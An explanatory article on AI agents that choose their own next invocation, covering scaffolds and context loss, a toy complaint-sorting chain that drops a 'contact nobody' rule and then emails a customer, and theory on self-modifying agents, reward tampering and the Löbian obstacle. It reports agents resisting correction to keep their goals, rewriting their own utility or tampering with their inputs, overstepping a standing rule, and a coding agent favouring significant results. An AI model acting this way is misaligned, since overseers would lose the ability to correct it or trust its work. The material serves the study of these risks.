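# AI agents that act by choosing their own next invocation

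## What it means for an agent to act only by calling itself

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs repeatedly until it has finished a task. Each run takes one text input, produces one text output, and is known as a *call* or invocation. Long tasks take many calls, and in most agents a fixed program determines the input to each one. In self-reinvocation, the agent does this itself, ending each call by writing the next call's input, starting a copy of itself, or choosing a modified program to run in its place. Whatever runs in the next call is the *successor*.

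Theorists have studied an extreme version, an agent whose only possible action is to choose what it will be next. Engineers have developed milder versions because the record of a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once. Both versions have the same difficulty. A person states the objective once, at the start of the chain of calls, and a much later call works towards it only if something has passed it on.

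### What a call receives

Training sets a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and using the model doesn't change them. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) explains that a model therefore keeps no memory from one conversation to the next, although some of the software around it stores notes. Anything the model needs that isn't in its weights must be in the *context*, which is all the text it can see during one call. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation history with every request. A newer option, still in beta, lets the server store the history between calls, but the model still needs that text in its context. Developers may also write the earlier "assistant" messages themselves, and the model has no memory of what the agent said to check them against.

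Because the agent has no memory of earlier calls, anyone who holds the input can run a call again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to build a statistical test that wouldn't work on a human analyst, who can't be reset. After a coding agent has analysed some data and reported a result, they reset it and rerun it on subsamples to see whether it picks the same analysis more often when the results look favourable. In a case on immigration and welfare support, the model GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search and still reselected its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

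The software that makes up for the missing memory is the *scaffold* (often called a "harness"). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. It builds the first prompt from permission rules, a note of the current folder and the user's request. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that reads a file. After a tool request, the scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the old prompt and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final message, which may be after hundreds of tool calls.

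Agents also leave files behind, but these act as memory only if something loads them into a later call. *AgSpec* (2026), a paper on coding agents, separates the workspace, where the files are, from the prompt, which holds only what the scaffold selects from them and often cuts short. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) states the general rule that only values in the active context can directly enter a model call. Agents can also lose information they don't save to a file, and some designers warn the model about this. The coding agents in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran for 30 hours at a time in a folder of their own, and their system prompt included the line "Anything not in your workspace will be forgotten."

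### The general scheme

Let $x_t$ be the input at step $t$. In the simplest self-calling design the output is the whole of the next input:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t)$$

A *launcher* then starts a call on $x_{t+1}$. The launcher may be a person, the scaffold, a timer or the agent's own code. The formula leaves out the launcher, but without one $x_{t+1}$ is just text that does nothing. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation to define models that manage their own context.

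The function $f$ consists of a program $P$ (the scaffold's code and the tools it offers) and the model's weights $\theta$. The step is then $x_{t+1} = P_t(\theta_t, x_t)$, and a successor can differ from its predecessor in its program, weights or input. Shao and colleagues changed the input and the weights separately. Adding one sentence to the prompt, with the program and weights unchanged, altered when a model shortened its context. They also trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to manage its context better, and its accuracy on a research benchmark rose from 28.8% to 42.5%. A changed program might offer a new tool or drop a safety check. Someone who wants to inspect a successor before it runs can read a new input, and can read and test a new program, but can judge billions of new weights mainly by trying them out.

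Input and program can also merge. O'Connor (2026), in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*, has the scaffold run the model's output as code:

$$\text{self-call}(\textit{prefix}) := \text{eval}(\text{complete}(\textit{prefix}))$$

Here "complete" makes the model continue a text, "eval" executes the result, and the executed code may contain the agent's next call to itself. Anyone who reads the next input in such a system is therefore also reading the next program.

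In a *pure chain*, each call's only output is the next call's input. Such a chain changes nothing outside itself, so an agent with goals about the world has no reason to prefer one successor to another. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context is equivalent to a finite state machine, a device with a fixed number of possible states. A pure chain without randomness must therefore eventually stop or repeat an earlier input and loop from there, although with $V$ possible tokens (word fragments) and a context of $C$ tokens, it could go through as many as $V^C$ inputs first. Nearly all working systems are *mixed designs*, in which a call also reads files, runs code or sends messages. Files give the agent storage beyond its context. Tools give it a second kind of output, which can do harm before anyone has looked at the next input.

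### Appending and rewriting

Ordinary text generation already has the self-calling form on a smaller scale. Within one call a model makes many passes, and each pass produces one token, which joins the end of the model's own next input. With $\oplus$ for joining two texts:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t \oplus f(x_t)$$

This process only appends text, so what the user wrote at the start stays in the context as long as everything fits. Finished work also stays after the model has no more use for it, which *PENCIL* (2025) calls the "write-only" limitation. *PENCIL* adds a way to erase text and proves that a model can then carry out any computation of $T$ steps and $S$ units of memory while generating on the order of $T$ tokens and holding at most on the order of $S$ tokens in context at once.

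Codex also appends to its prompt from call to call. Bolin points out that the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse its computation on the unchanged part. Even when a user changes the permission settings mid-conversation, the scaffold adds a new message and leaves the old one in place. It uses *compaction*, which replaces the history with a shorter version, only when the conversation passes a length limit.

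Most self-calling agents can rewrite their text, so they can delete parts of it. O'Connor's formalism makes the difference between appending and rewriting exact. An "agentic machine" has a set of states, a function that turns a state into a prompt, and a harness function $h$ that takes a state and the model's output $c$ and returns the next state. Suppose the states are texts and the model sees the whole text. If the harness appends the output, so that $h(x, c) = x \oplus c$, one call starting from $x$ can reach only texts that begin with $x$. If it replaces the text with the output, so that $h(x, c) = c$, one call can reach any text, including one that shares no sentence with what the person wrote.

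A middle approach, described in *Editing as Language* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026), divides the context into numbered blocks and trains a model to drop, rewrite or append blocks as it works. On a turn with no edits, the context grows. Designers accept deletion because of its gains. One of the paper's two models solved 5.6 percentage points more tasks on average across four benchmarks, with 36% fewer tokens. The software that carries out the edits leaves the edit commands out of the next context, so the successor receives the shortened text without the instruction that shortened it. The software also checks permissions before each edit, and the scheme includes a marker for locked blocks. A locked block would be a natural place for a rule that ought to last.

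### Replacing and returning

A call can start another call to replace it and then end. It can also start a *sub-call*, wait for the answer and carry on, as a program does when it calls a function. Recursive language models, which O'Connor names as the closest existing system, use sub-calls. The model writes code that can start further calls on parts of a problem, and once that code has run, the scaffold issues the main agent's next turn and keeps its history. O'Connor's own system allows both kinds of call. In a mock auction, the main program made three self-calls to collect sealed bids and then picked the highest. On ordinary benchmark tasks, the models typically made one self-call per turn and passed the work along.

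When a sub-call returns a bad answer, the caller still has the original instructions in its context and can reject the answer. A successor that replaces its caller has no caller left to check its work, so only the scaffold or the person can compare that work with what the person asked for.

### A rule lost in three calls

Suppose an agent has to sort six customer complaints, two per call. The scaffold gives every call a tool for sending email and starts the next call on whatever text the last one wrote. A person writes the first input:

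> Sort these complaints into billing, delivery or other. Don't contact anyone. Sort two, then write the input for your next call.
> (1) Charged twice for one lamp. (2) Parcel left in the rain. (3) Refund never came. (4) Courier went to the wrong house. (5) From Dana: "It is still wrong. Please sort this out." (6) Box arrived empty.

The first call writes the second input:

> Sort two complaints per call into billing, delivery or other, then write the next input. Do not contact anyone.
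> Done: (1) billing, (2) delivery.
> Left: (3) Refund never came. (4) Courier went to the wrong house. (5) From Dana: "It is still wrong. Please sort this out." (6) Box arrived empty.

The second call writes the third:

> Finish sorting the complaints into billing, delivery or other. Numbers 1 and 3 are sorted as billing, and 2 and 4 as delivery. Numbers 5 and 6 are left. In number 5, Dana wrote, "It is still wrong. Please sort this out." This is too vague to place without more detail. In number 6, the box arrived empty.

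The third call files number 6 under delivery and emails Dana to ask what is wrong. Nothing in its input forbids this. The second call's summary was fair by the usual standard, since it kept the progress and the open problem and left out only a sentence that had not yet been relevant. Researchers have measured this kind of loss in real agents.

"Contact nobody" is a *standing rule*, an instruction that should hold for the whole task. The email is an example of *goal drift*, in which the agent's behaviour moves away from the objective it first received. The rule disappears when the second call writes its output, before any drift occurs. If Dana's complaint had been clearer, the third call would have finished without incident and the results would have looked perfect. Drift can also happen when the rule isn't lost. An appending chain would have kept the rule in the model's input, but a model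 can still break a rule it has been given.

An *oversight point* is a moment at which a person or a separate program can inspect, change or stop what comes next. The example has one between the second and third calls, after the new input is created but before it runs. A checker who compares this input with the first will find the missing sentence, but the new input looks like a sensible request when read alone, so the original has to be kept somewhere outside the chain.

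The next oversight point comes after the request to send an email and before the email is sent. The documentation of Strands, a software kit for building agents, shows how a scaffold can provide both oversight points. Strands emits an event before and after each model call and each use of a tool, and developers can attach their own checks to these events or pause the agent for human input. Budgets provide less oversight because Strands checks its limits on turns and tokens only at the start of each loop, after the tools from the previous turn have run. A cap of three turns would therefore let the email to Dana go out.

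The scaffold could also put the rule $r$ at the top of every input, so that $x_{t+1} = r \oplus f(x_t)$. The rule would then no longer depend on a summary to carry it forward. But someone would have to decide beforehand which sentences count as rules, which is easy for "Contact nobody" and much harder for the things a customer-service team takes for granted.

### Four questions to ask of any chain

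A person wrote the first of the three inputs above, and the agent wrote the other two. In Codex, the scaffold assembles the next input from the model's output and tool results.

In both cases the scaffold starts the next call, but only on a cue from the model. Codex continues as long as the model requests tools, and the complaint sorter stops when a call writes no further input.

The weights, the scaffold's code and the email tool carry over unchanged from one invocation of the sorter to the next, but none of the person's words are guaranteed to. Codex carries over the entire earlier prompt until it compacts.

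The sorter's inputs are plain text, so a person could read each one before it runs. Codex is harder to follow after compaction because the shortened history Bolin describes includes an encrypted item that the user cannot read.

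## A formal agent that names its own next policy

The complaint sorter went wrong when its second call left a rule out of the input it wrote. A perfectly rational agent that knew what each possible successor would do might never make such a choice. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a result of this kind for an idealised agent that chooses its own next *policy*, a complete rule for how to act in any situation. The result holds only if the agent values the future in one particular way. Later work found that an agent whose first choice is very slightly worse than the best one can still end up with a worthless successor many steps later.

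### Where the model comes from

The idea of making an agent's next program part of its action goes back to *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011). Orseau and Ring gave an idealised agent the power to rewrite its own code, and used a test case, the "Simpleton Gambit", to test whether it would do so to its own detriment. The environment could read the agent's code but not change it. In the companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau also let the environment overwrite the code, which made the agent mortal.

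*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), published a year later, describes the version closest to a self-calling language model. At each step, the current policy receives only the latest observation and outputs an action and the policy for the next step. The new policy might be the old code with the latest observation written into it. Like a model in a pure chain, such an agent remembers only what it writes into its successor.

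Orseau and Ring then weaken the agent's control by having the policy only propose a successor, while the environment determines which policy runs. In a chain of calls, the launcher has this power, and so does anyone who can edit the next input before it runs. Since the environment can now read and write everything through the agent's code, the formalism no longer needs separate actions and observations, and the final formula assigns a value to a sequence of policies alone.

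Everitt and colleagues use a simpler model. Whatever policy the agent chooses does run, and every policy sees the complete history.

### Policy, belief, utility and discount

Time passes in steps. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which is whatever it observes in return. The history $h_t = a_1 e_1 \dots a_t e_t$ records everything up to that point. A policy $\pi$ turns each history into the next action. A *belief* $\rho$ gives the probability of each possible percept after a given history and action. A *utility function* $u$ scores each history between 0 and 1, and a *discount factor* $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, makes later scores count for less. The agent tries to maximise the expected value of

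$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} u(h_t)$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a point of utility ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 now. An agent that scored 1 at every step forever would get a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, the maximum possible.

To let the agent modify itself, Everitt and colleagues split each action in two:

$$a_t = (\check{a}_t,\, p_{t+1})$$

The *world action* $\check{a}_t$ affects the environment. The second part, $p_{t+1}$, is the name of the policy that will choose the next action. A fixed lookup rule $\iota$ turns this name into the policy $\pi_{t+1} = \iota(p_{t+1})$. The names could be computer programs, with an interpreter as the lookup rule. For a language model, the name could be the text of the next input, which the weights and scaffold would turn into behaviour. An agent can keep its current policy by naming it again.

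Learning doesn't count as self-modification here. An agent can improve with experience while following a single policy, because that policy already specifies how to act after each possible history. A chain that only appends to its context is similar, since one fixed model responds to a growing record. A chain that rewrites its context doesn't fit this description, because the successor no longer receives the whole record.

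The agent names policies because it can't output them directly. Everitt and colleagues show this with a general counting argument that if every policy could serve as its own name, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Even with names, some policies are left out. If the names are finite strings of text, all the named policies can be listed in order, and so can all the possible histories. Some policy then acts differently from the first listed policy on the first history, differently from the second policy on the second history, and so on. This policy differs from every policy on the list, so it has no name. The missing names matter little, because Everitt and colleagues also prove that a designer can always add a name for an optimal policy.

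In a second version of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The successor then does whatever is best according to the new function.

### Three ways to value a successor

An agent that can change itself has to settle two things when it evaluates an action. It needs a utility function to score future events, and it needs an assumption about which policy will be acting by then. Everitt and colleagues compare three combinations. Below, $Q$ is the value of an action, $V$ is the value of carrying on under the policy in the superscript, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the next percept:

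$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{t+1}(h_t) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h_t)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_t) + \gamma V_t^{\pi}(h_t)\right]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t(h_t) + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}(h_t)\right]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Under the hedonistic agent's scoring, this command earns the maximum of $1/(1-\gamma)$ whatever happens on the board, and they prove that a policy of always making this change is optimal. After the change, the agent may play any moves at all. In the worst case, it becomes a "survival agent" that cares only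 about staying in operation to keep receiving maximum utility. The result holds even for a variant that correctly predicts what its successors will do.

The ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing the actions. It therefore assigns equal value to two actions that have the same world action but name different next policies. It has no incentive to change itself or to avoid doing so, so it can damage itself by accident. One example in the paper is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

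The realistic agent uses its current utility function and takes into account that its successor will act next. If a candidate successor would do worse than the original policy after some percept that could actually occur, naming it has a lower value than taking the same world action and naming the original policy, so an optimal agent won't name it. The same reasoning applies to the policy it names instead, and to every policy after that. Everitt and colleagues conclude that each policy in the chain acts as well as the first one, judged by the first utility function. The agent may still make changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way. The realistic chess player leaves the bug alone because a successor that is satisfied with any position would win fewer games.

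The guarantee covers only histories that the agent can actually reach. A successor may contain terrible instructions for a situation that never comes up.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result for policies that return an action and a next policy. His agent never switches policy, provided that it would do so only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues removed this condition, so their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. They point out that Hibbard's guarantee would hold even for an ignorant agent, because an agent that is indifferent between staying and switching will stay if a tie-breaking rule requires it.

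Self-modification is therefore harmless only when the agent foresees what its successor will do and judges the outcome by its present utility function. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. The theorems give the conditions under which his argument holds.

### A preserved goal may be the wrong one

"Harmless" here means harmless by the standard of the first utility function. If the designers wrote that function badly and want to replace it, the realistic agent will resist. Everitt and colleagues list two related problems. An agent built to learn its goals over time may modify itself to stop learning, and an agent built to explore may stop because exploring lowers utility.

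The theorem also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the information its utility function receives. The realistic chess player could alter the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau calculated that a reward-seeking agent with an average honest reward of $\bar r$ would tamper with its own inputs if it thought the probability that it could do so was above $1/(2-\bar r)$, and possibly at lower probabilities. For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

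*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a small grid world in which an agent may avoid correction to preserve its goal. The agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake. An agent that judges by its current reward function and foresees the correction avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though its current goal will govern all its future actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

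The second of these agents has much the same blind spot as the ignorant agent of 2016. The blind spot put the 2016 agent at risk of damaging itself, but it lets people correct the later one. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the right design depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The designer of a chain of calls faces the same choice. A call that protects the original instructions from every change would have kept the rule "Don't contact anyone", but it might also undo an edit that a person makes halfway through.

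### When the agent can only choose its successor

Everitt and colleagues always give the agent world actions to choose between. They don't work out the pure chain, but the answer follows from their definitions.

Suppose there is only one world action, $w$, such as "wait". Every action then has the form $(w, p_{t+1})$, so the agent chooses only a name. Deleting the names from the history leaves $w e_1 w e_2 w e_3 \dots$, which the agent influences only if the percepts depend on the names.

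Everitt and colleagues assume that they don't. In their model the belief is *modification-independent*, which means that the probability of each percept depends only on past world actions and percepts. Every choice of successors therefore leads to the same probabilities. They make the same assumption about utility, so the names don't affect the scores either. For every first policy $\pi$, the realistic value is

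$$V^{\text{realistic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} u(w e_1 \dots w e_t)\right] = c$$

with the same constant $c$ each time. The argument works equally well from any later step, so all successors tie throughout the chain. A careful plan and a page of gibberish have the same value. The theorem about realistic agents remains true, but it no longer protects anything, because every policy is now optimal and the agent may choose any of them.

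The constant needn't be zero. The agent might observe good news and score highly for it, but nothing it does makes good news more likely.

Now suppose the tenth call sends someone an answer, and a correct answer earns one point at that step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a first call that leads to a correct answer has a discounted value of $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The first nine calls still change nothing outside the chain, but the agent now has a reason to choose them well. Under the two independence assumptions, an agent can prefer one next call to another only if some call's output eventually reaches the world outside the chain.

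Dropping either assumption can also break the tie. Ring and Orseau define an agent that scores 1 as long as its code stays the same and 0 otherwise. In a pure chain, this agent would always name itself, because its utility depends on its own code. A hedonistic agent that could choose its next utility function would prefer the one that always returns 1.

The assumption about belief fails when someone reads the agent's choice and reacts to it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* splits modification-independence into three assumptions and describes what can go wrong without them. For example, an agent might alter its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate, or to learn something useful from the user's reaction. An oversight point in a pure chain has the same effect, because a person reads each input before it runs. The input then becomes a message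 to that person, and an agent with goals about the world may have reasons to write it with that person in mind.

### How a small shortfall grows

The theorem for realistic agents requires a perfect first choice. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens when the choice is only nearly perfect. They call an agent an $\varepsilon$-optimizer if the expected value of its policy, including everything its successors will do, is at most $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. Their theorem needs this to be true only at the start, before the agent has done anything. By step $t$, the expected loss from that point onwards can be as large as

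$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term in the formula follows from discounting. A loss of $\delta$ from step $t$ onwards counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The total loss from step 1 is at most $\varepsilon$, so $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon/\gamma^{t-1}$. The second term is the largest possible loss.

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss rises from 0.01 at the first step to about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. It grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step, or about 11% here, and reaches the maximum of 10 by step 67, when the successor may be worthless. For a more patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and the same $\varepsilon$, the possible loss doesn't reach its maximum of 100 until step 918.

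Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that nearly reaches this limit. Each policy names the next one on a list. With the same numbers, the policies do the right thing and earn the full point at each step through step 66, then do the wrong thing and earn nothing from step 67 onwards. The total loss, discounted to step 1, is $0.9^{66} \times 10$, or about 0.0095, which is within the permitted 0.01.

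This agent behaves perfectly for 66 steps. Its loss grows because a failure already in the first plan is getting closer, not because mistakes accumulate from one call to the next. Discounting gave that failure too little weight for the first policy to avoid it. The paper sometimes describes its result as drift that can happen even with a bounded error at every step, but the theorem assumes a weaker condition. If each successor also came within $\varepsilon$ of the best from its own step onwards, the loss would never exceed $\varepsilon$. The agent in the example fails this stricter test at step 2, when the future loss is already about 0.0106, but a checker would have to foresee what happens at step 67 to notice.

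Tětek and colleagues say that $\varepsilon$-optimizers that can't modify themselves don't deteriorate in this way. That is true if the fixed policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best after every history. If it only has to do so at the start, it could also work for 66 steps and then stop, since a policy can depend on how much time has passed. Self-modification matters because a good first policy may choose a successor that doesn't meet the same standard.

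The formula also describes an average over possible percepts, and an unlucky agent can do much worse. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose the first policy picks a successor that works well unless a percept with a probability of 1 in 1,000 arrives. If it does, the successor earns nothing from then on. The expected loss at the start is only 0.009, but an unlucky agent loses the value of its whole future after a single step.

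### Errors that stay the same size

Tětek and colleagues analysed agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. These errors don't grow over time. For example, an agent with a wrong belief picks a successor that is best according to that belief, so the successor has the same error and no new ones.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and scores that are off by up to 0.01, the agent can lose at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.2$. The factor of 2 arises because the agent may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it should have picked. For a belief whose probabilities are off by up to 0.01, the limit is

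$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

or about 1.65 out of 10. Both limits are the same at step 1,000 as at step 1.

An error that doesn't grow can still be large. If the correct discount factor is 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, the formula that Tětek and colleagues derive for this case gives a possible loss of about 87 out of 100. At 0.9, good results in the first seven steps outweigh good results in all the steps that follow, so the agent will sacrifice the later results to get the earlier ones. The exponential loss has a related cause. It becomes serious when designers care about the long run and have added discounting only to make the calculation manageable. Tětek and colleagues note that it needn't worry anyone who cares as little about the distant future as the discounting implies.

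### How far the results carry over

The exponential formula gives the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that actual agents needn't do so badly. In their model, an agent may choose any flaw within its allowance, including one designed to do damage later. Random errors could behave quite differently. The researchers expect the same long-run pattern under other realistic models of error but leave that for future work.

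Both papers also let the agent turn into anything that has a name, at any step. Most self-calling language models have less freedom, since the weights and much of the scaffold stay fixed while the input changes. Tětek and colleagues reply that an agent in a complex environment may get around such limits over a long enough period. The range of possible successors also affects whether a learner can be guaranteed to generalise from its data, whatever the source of the data. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) shows that such guarantees survive self-modification if and only if the whole family of predictors the learner could reach has bounded capacity, where capacity measures how many different patterns a family can fit. A designer who wants this protection therefore has to limit everything the learner could become.

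Neither analysis includes anyone who corrects the agent. A person who could replace a failing successor at step 67 would limit the loss. Tětek and colleagues present their result as an argument for more research on agents that accept correction. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues would resist being replaced by an agent with a different goal.

The least realistic assumption may be that the agent knows what its successors will do. Everitt and colleagues describe relaxing it as an important next step. The second call of the complaint sorter made no such prediction when it wrote its summary, and the drift that researchers have measured in language models doesn't require calculating expected utility. Instead of assuming this knowledge, the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Proofs about one's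 own successors raise other problems. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) showed that one naive way of reasoning about successors lets an agent put off an important task for ever.

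## Choosing a successor by proof: the Gödel machine and Löb's theorem

The Gödel machine's proof requirement is hard to meet. An agent that requires proof before approving a successor cannot approve one that reasons the same way it does, even an exact copy. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### How the Gödel machine rewrites itself

The machine that Schmidhuber (2003) describes in *Gödel Machines* starts with two programs. One acts in the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The designers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the starting software, what they know about the environment, and the machine's utility. This is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

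$$u = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{L} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$ and $L$ is the machine's last step. The axioms also penalize computation, including the time the machine spends looking for proofs.

The proof searcher tries out short programs, each of which can write a candidate replacement and build a proof about it. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom, for example, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. No instruction can add an unjustified line, so a finished proof needs no further checking. The search ends when the last line of a proof has this form:

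$$u(\text{switch at } t_1) > u(\text{keep searching at } t_1)$$

The time $t_1$ is set slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. After $t_1$, a built-in routine transfers control to the new program. The new program may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock. It may also replace the proof searcher and the rule that only a proved improvement can run.

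Schmidhuber proves that the machine never accepts a small improvement when waiting for a bigger one would be better. The option to keep searching includes every replacement that the searcher might find later, so a switch that is better than searching on is also better than waiting for any of those replacements. The result assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. In a relaxed version, the machine may also switch when it can prove that the change does no harm.

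The search can be extremely slow because the searcher gives each program a share of its time that shrinks with the program's length. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one step in $10^{20}$. Schmidhuber's guarantee of efficiency ignores constant factors of this kind, and he relies on the machine to find a faster searcher. The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove to be one, however large.

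The designers influence the machine almost entirely at the start, when they write the axioms. The proof is in the machine's memory before the switch, but the design includes no pause for a person to read it.

### Löb's theorem

A *theory* $T$ is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving theorems from them. Logicians write $T \vdash \varphi$ for "$T$ proves the sentence $\varphi$". A theory strong enough for arithmetic can express facts about its own proofs. The sentence $\Box_T\,\varphi$, written in the language of $T$ itself, means "$T$ proves $\varphi$".

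Someone who trusts $T$ believes that whatever $T$ proves is true. Löb's theorem limits how much of this trust $T$ can prove. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true", then $T$ already proves $\varphi$ itself:

$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box_T\,\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The proof needs three properties of provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) lists as the Löb conditions. When $T$ proves something, it also proves that it does (necessitation). If $T$ proves both "$A$ implies $B$" and $A$, it proves $B$, and $T$ can prove this fact about itself (axiom K). $T$ also proves that whatever is provable is provably provable (axiom 4). The last ingredient is a self-referential sentence $\psi$, which is equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". Writing $\Box$ for $\Box_T$, the argument runs as follows:

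1. $T$ proves $\psi \rightarrow (\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi)$, by the choice of $\psi$.
2. Necessitation and K then give $\Box\psi \rightarrow (\Box\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$.
3. Axiom 4 gives $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\Box\psi$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
4. By assumption $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, so it proves $\Box\psi \rightarrow \varphi$.
5. That last sentence is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$ and, by necessitation, $\Box\psi$.
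6. Steps 4 and 5 together give $\varphi$.

Now let $\varphi$ be the sentence $0 = 1$. If $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $0 = 1$, then $0 = 1$", then $T$ also proves $0 = 1$. So if $T$ proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't approve its own kind

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) applied the theorem to agents that build other agents. They wanted an agent whose decision system would approve a very similar successor, which would approve another, so that the design repeated like tiles.

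Take an agent with the complaint sorter's rule, "Don't contact anyone". It performs an action $b$ only if it finds a proof in $T$ of $\text{Safe}(b)$, the statement that $b$ leads to no message being sent, directly or through any later successor. It's considering a successor that follows the same procedure with a theory $T'$.

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will perform an action $b'$ only if $T'$ proves $\text{Safe}(b')$.
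2. The agent needs to conclude that whatever the successor does really will be safe.
3. To get from step 1 to step 2, it must prove $\Box_{T'}\,\text{Safe}(b') \rightarrow \text{Safe}(b')$ in $T$ for every action $b'$ that the successor might take.
4. Suppose the successor uses the same theory, so that $T' = T$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ must then prove $\text{Safe}(b')$ for every one of these actions, including "email Dana".

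If the theorems of $T$ are true, $T$ doesn't prove that emailing Dana is safe, so it can't prove the sentence in step 3 either, and the agent has no grounds for building the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle*. Fallenstein and Soares find the same obstacle using expected utilities. Their agent has a default policy and departs from it only if it can prove that the alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor with the same theory, it would have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst possible policy.

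The Gödel machine runs into the obstacle when it considers switching to another Gödel machine with the same axioms. Fallenstein and Soares also found that the machine can't show that a given switch is strictly better than not switching, because it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they are, it can prove anything, so even without switching it might happen to "prove" the merits of the best possible policy and adopt it.

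Some rewrites avoid both difficulties. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. A program that only presses the lever doesn't rely on proofs, so the machine doesn't have to trust the program's reasoning, and no alternative can earn more.

### A chain of four calls

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus axioms stating that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the same kind of axioms about $T_1$, and so on. Löb's theorem allows this because the axioms added at each step are only about what the previous theory proves.

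Suppose the complaint sorter has ten complaints, handles two per call, and starts with $T_3$:

| Call | Theory | Successor it can approve | Complaints sorted by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T_3$ | One that uses $T_2$ | 2 |
| 2 | $T_2$ | One that uses $T_1$ | 4 |
| 3 | $T_1$ | One that uses $T_0$ | 6 |
| 4 | $T_0$ | None that relies on $T_0$ | 8 |

Call 1 doesn't have to examine calls 3 and 4, because call 2 will start call 3 only if $T_2$ proves that doing so is safe, and call 1 accepts everything $T_2$ proves. The same reasoning applies down the chain until call 4, which has no theory below its own to give a successor. Call 4 could still write a simple script for the last two complaints if it could prove every step safe, but it can't start another call that chooses its own actions based on proofs in $T_0$.

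Fallenstein and Soares point out that starting from $T_7$ allows seven rewrites. Starting from $T_{1000}$ would allow a thousand. Designers would have to choose the number in advance, and each successor could prove less than its predecessor. If each call has to approve the next, an unchanged copy also uses up a level, so a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls would need hundreds of levels even if it never altered itself.

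### Too much trust

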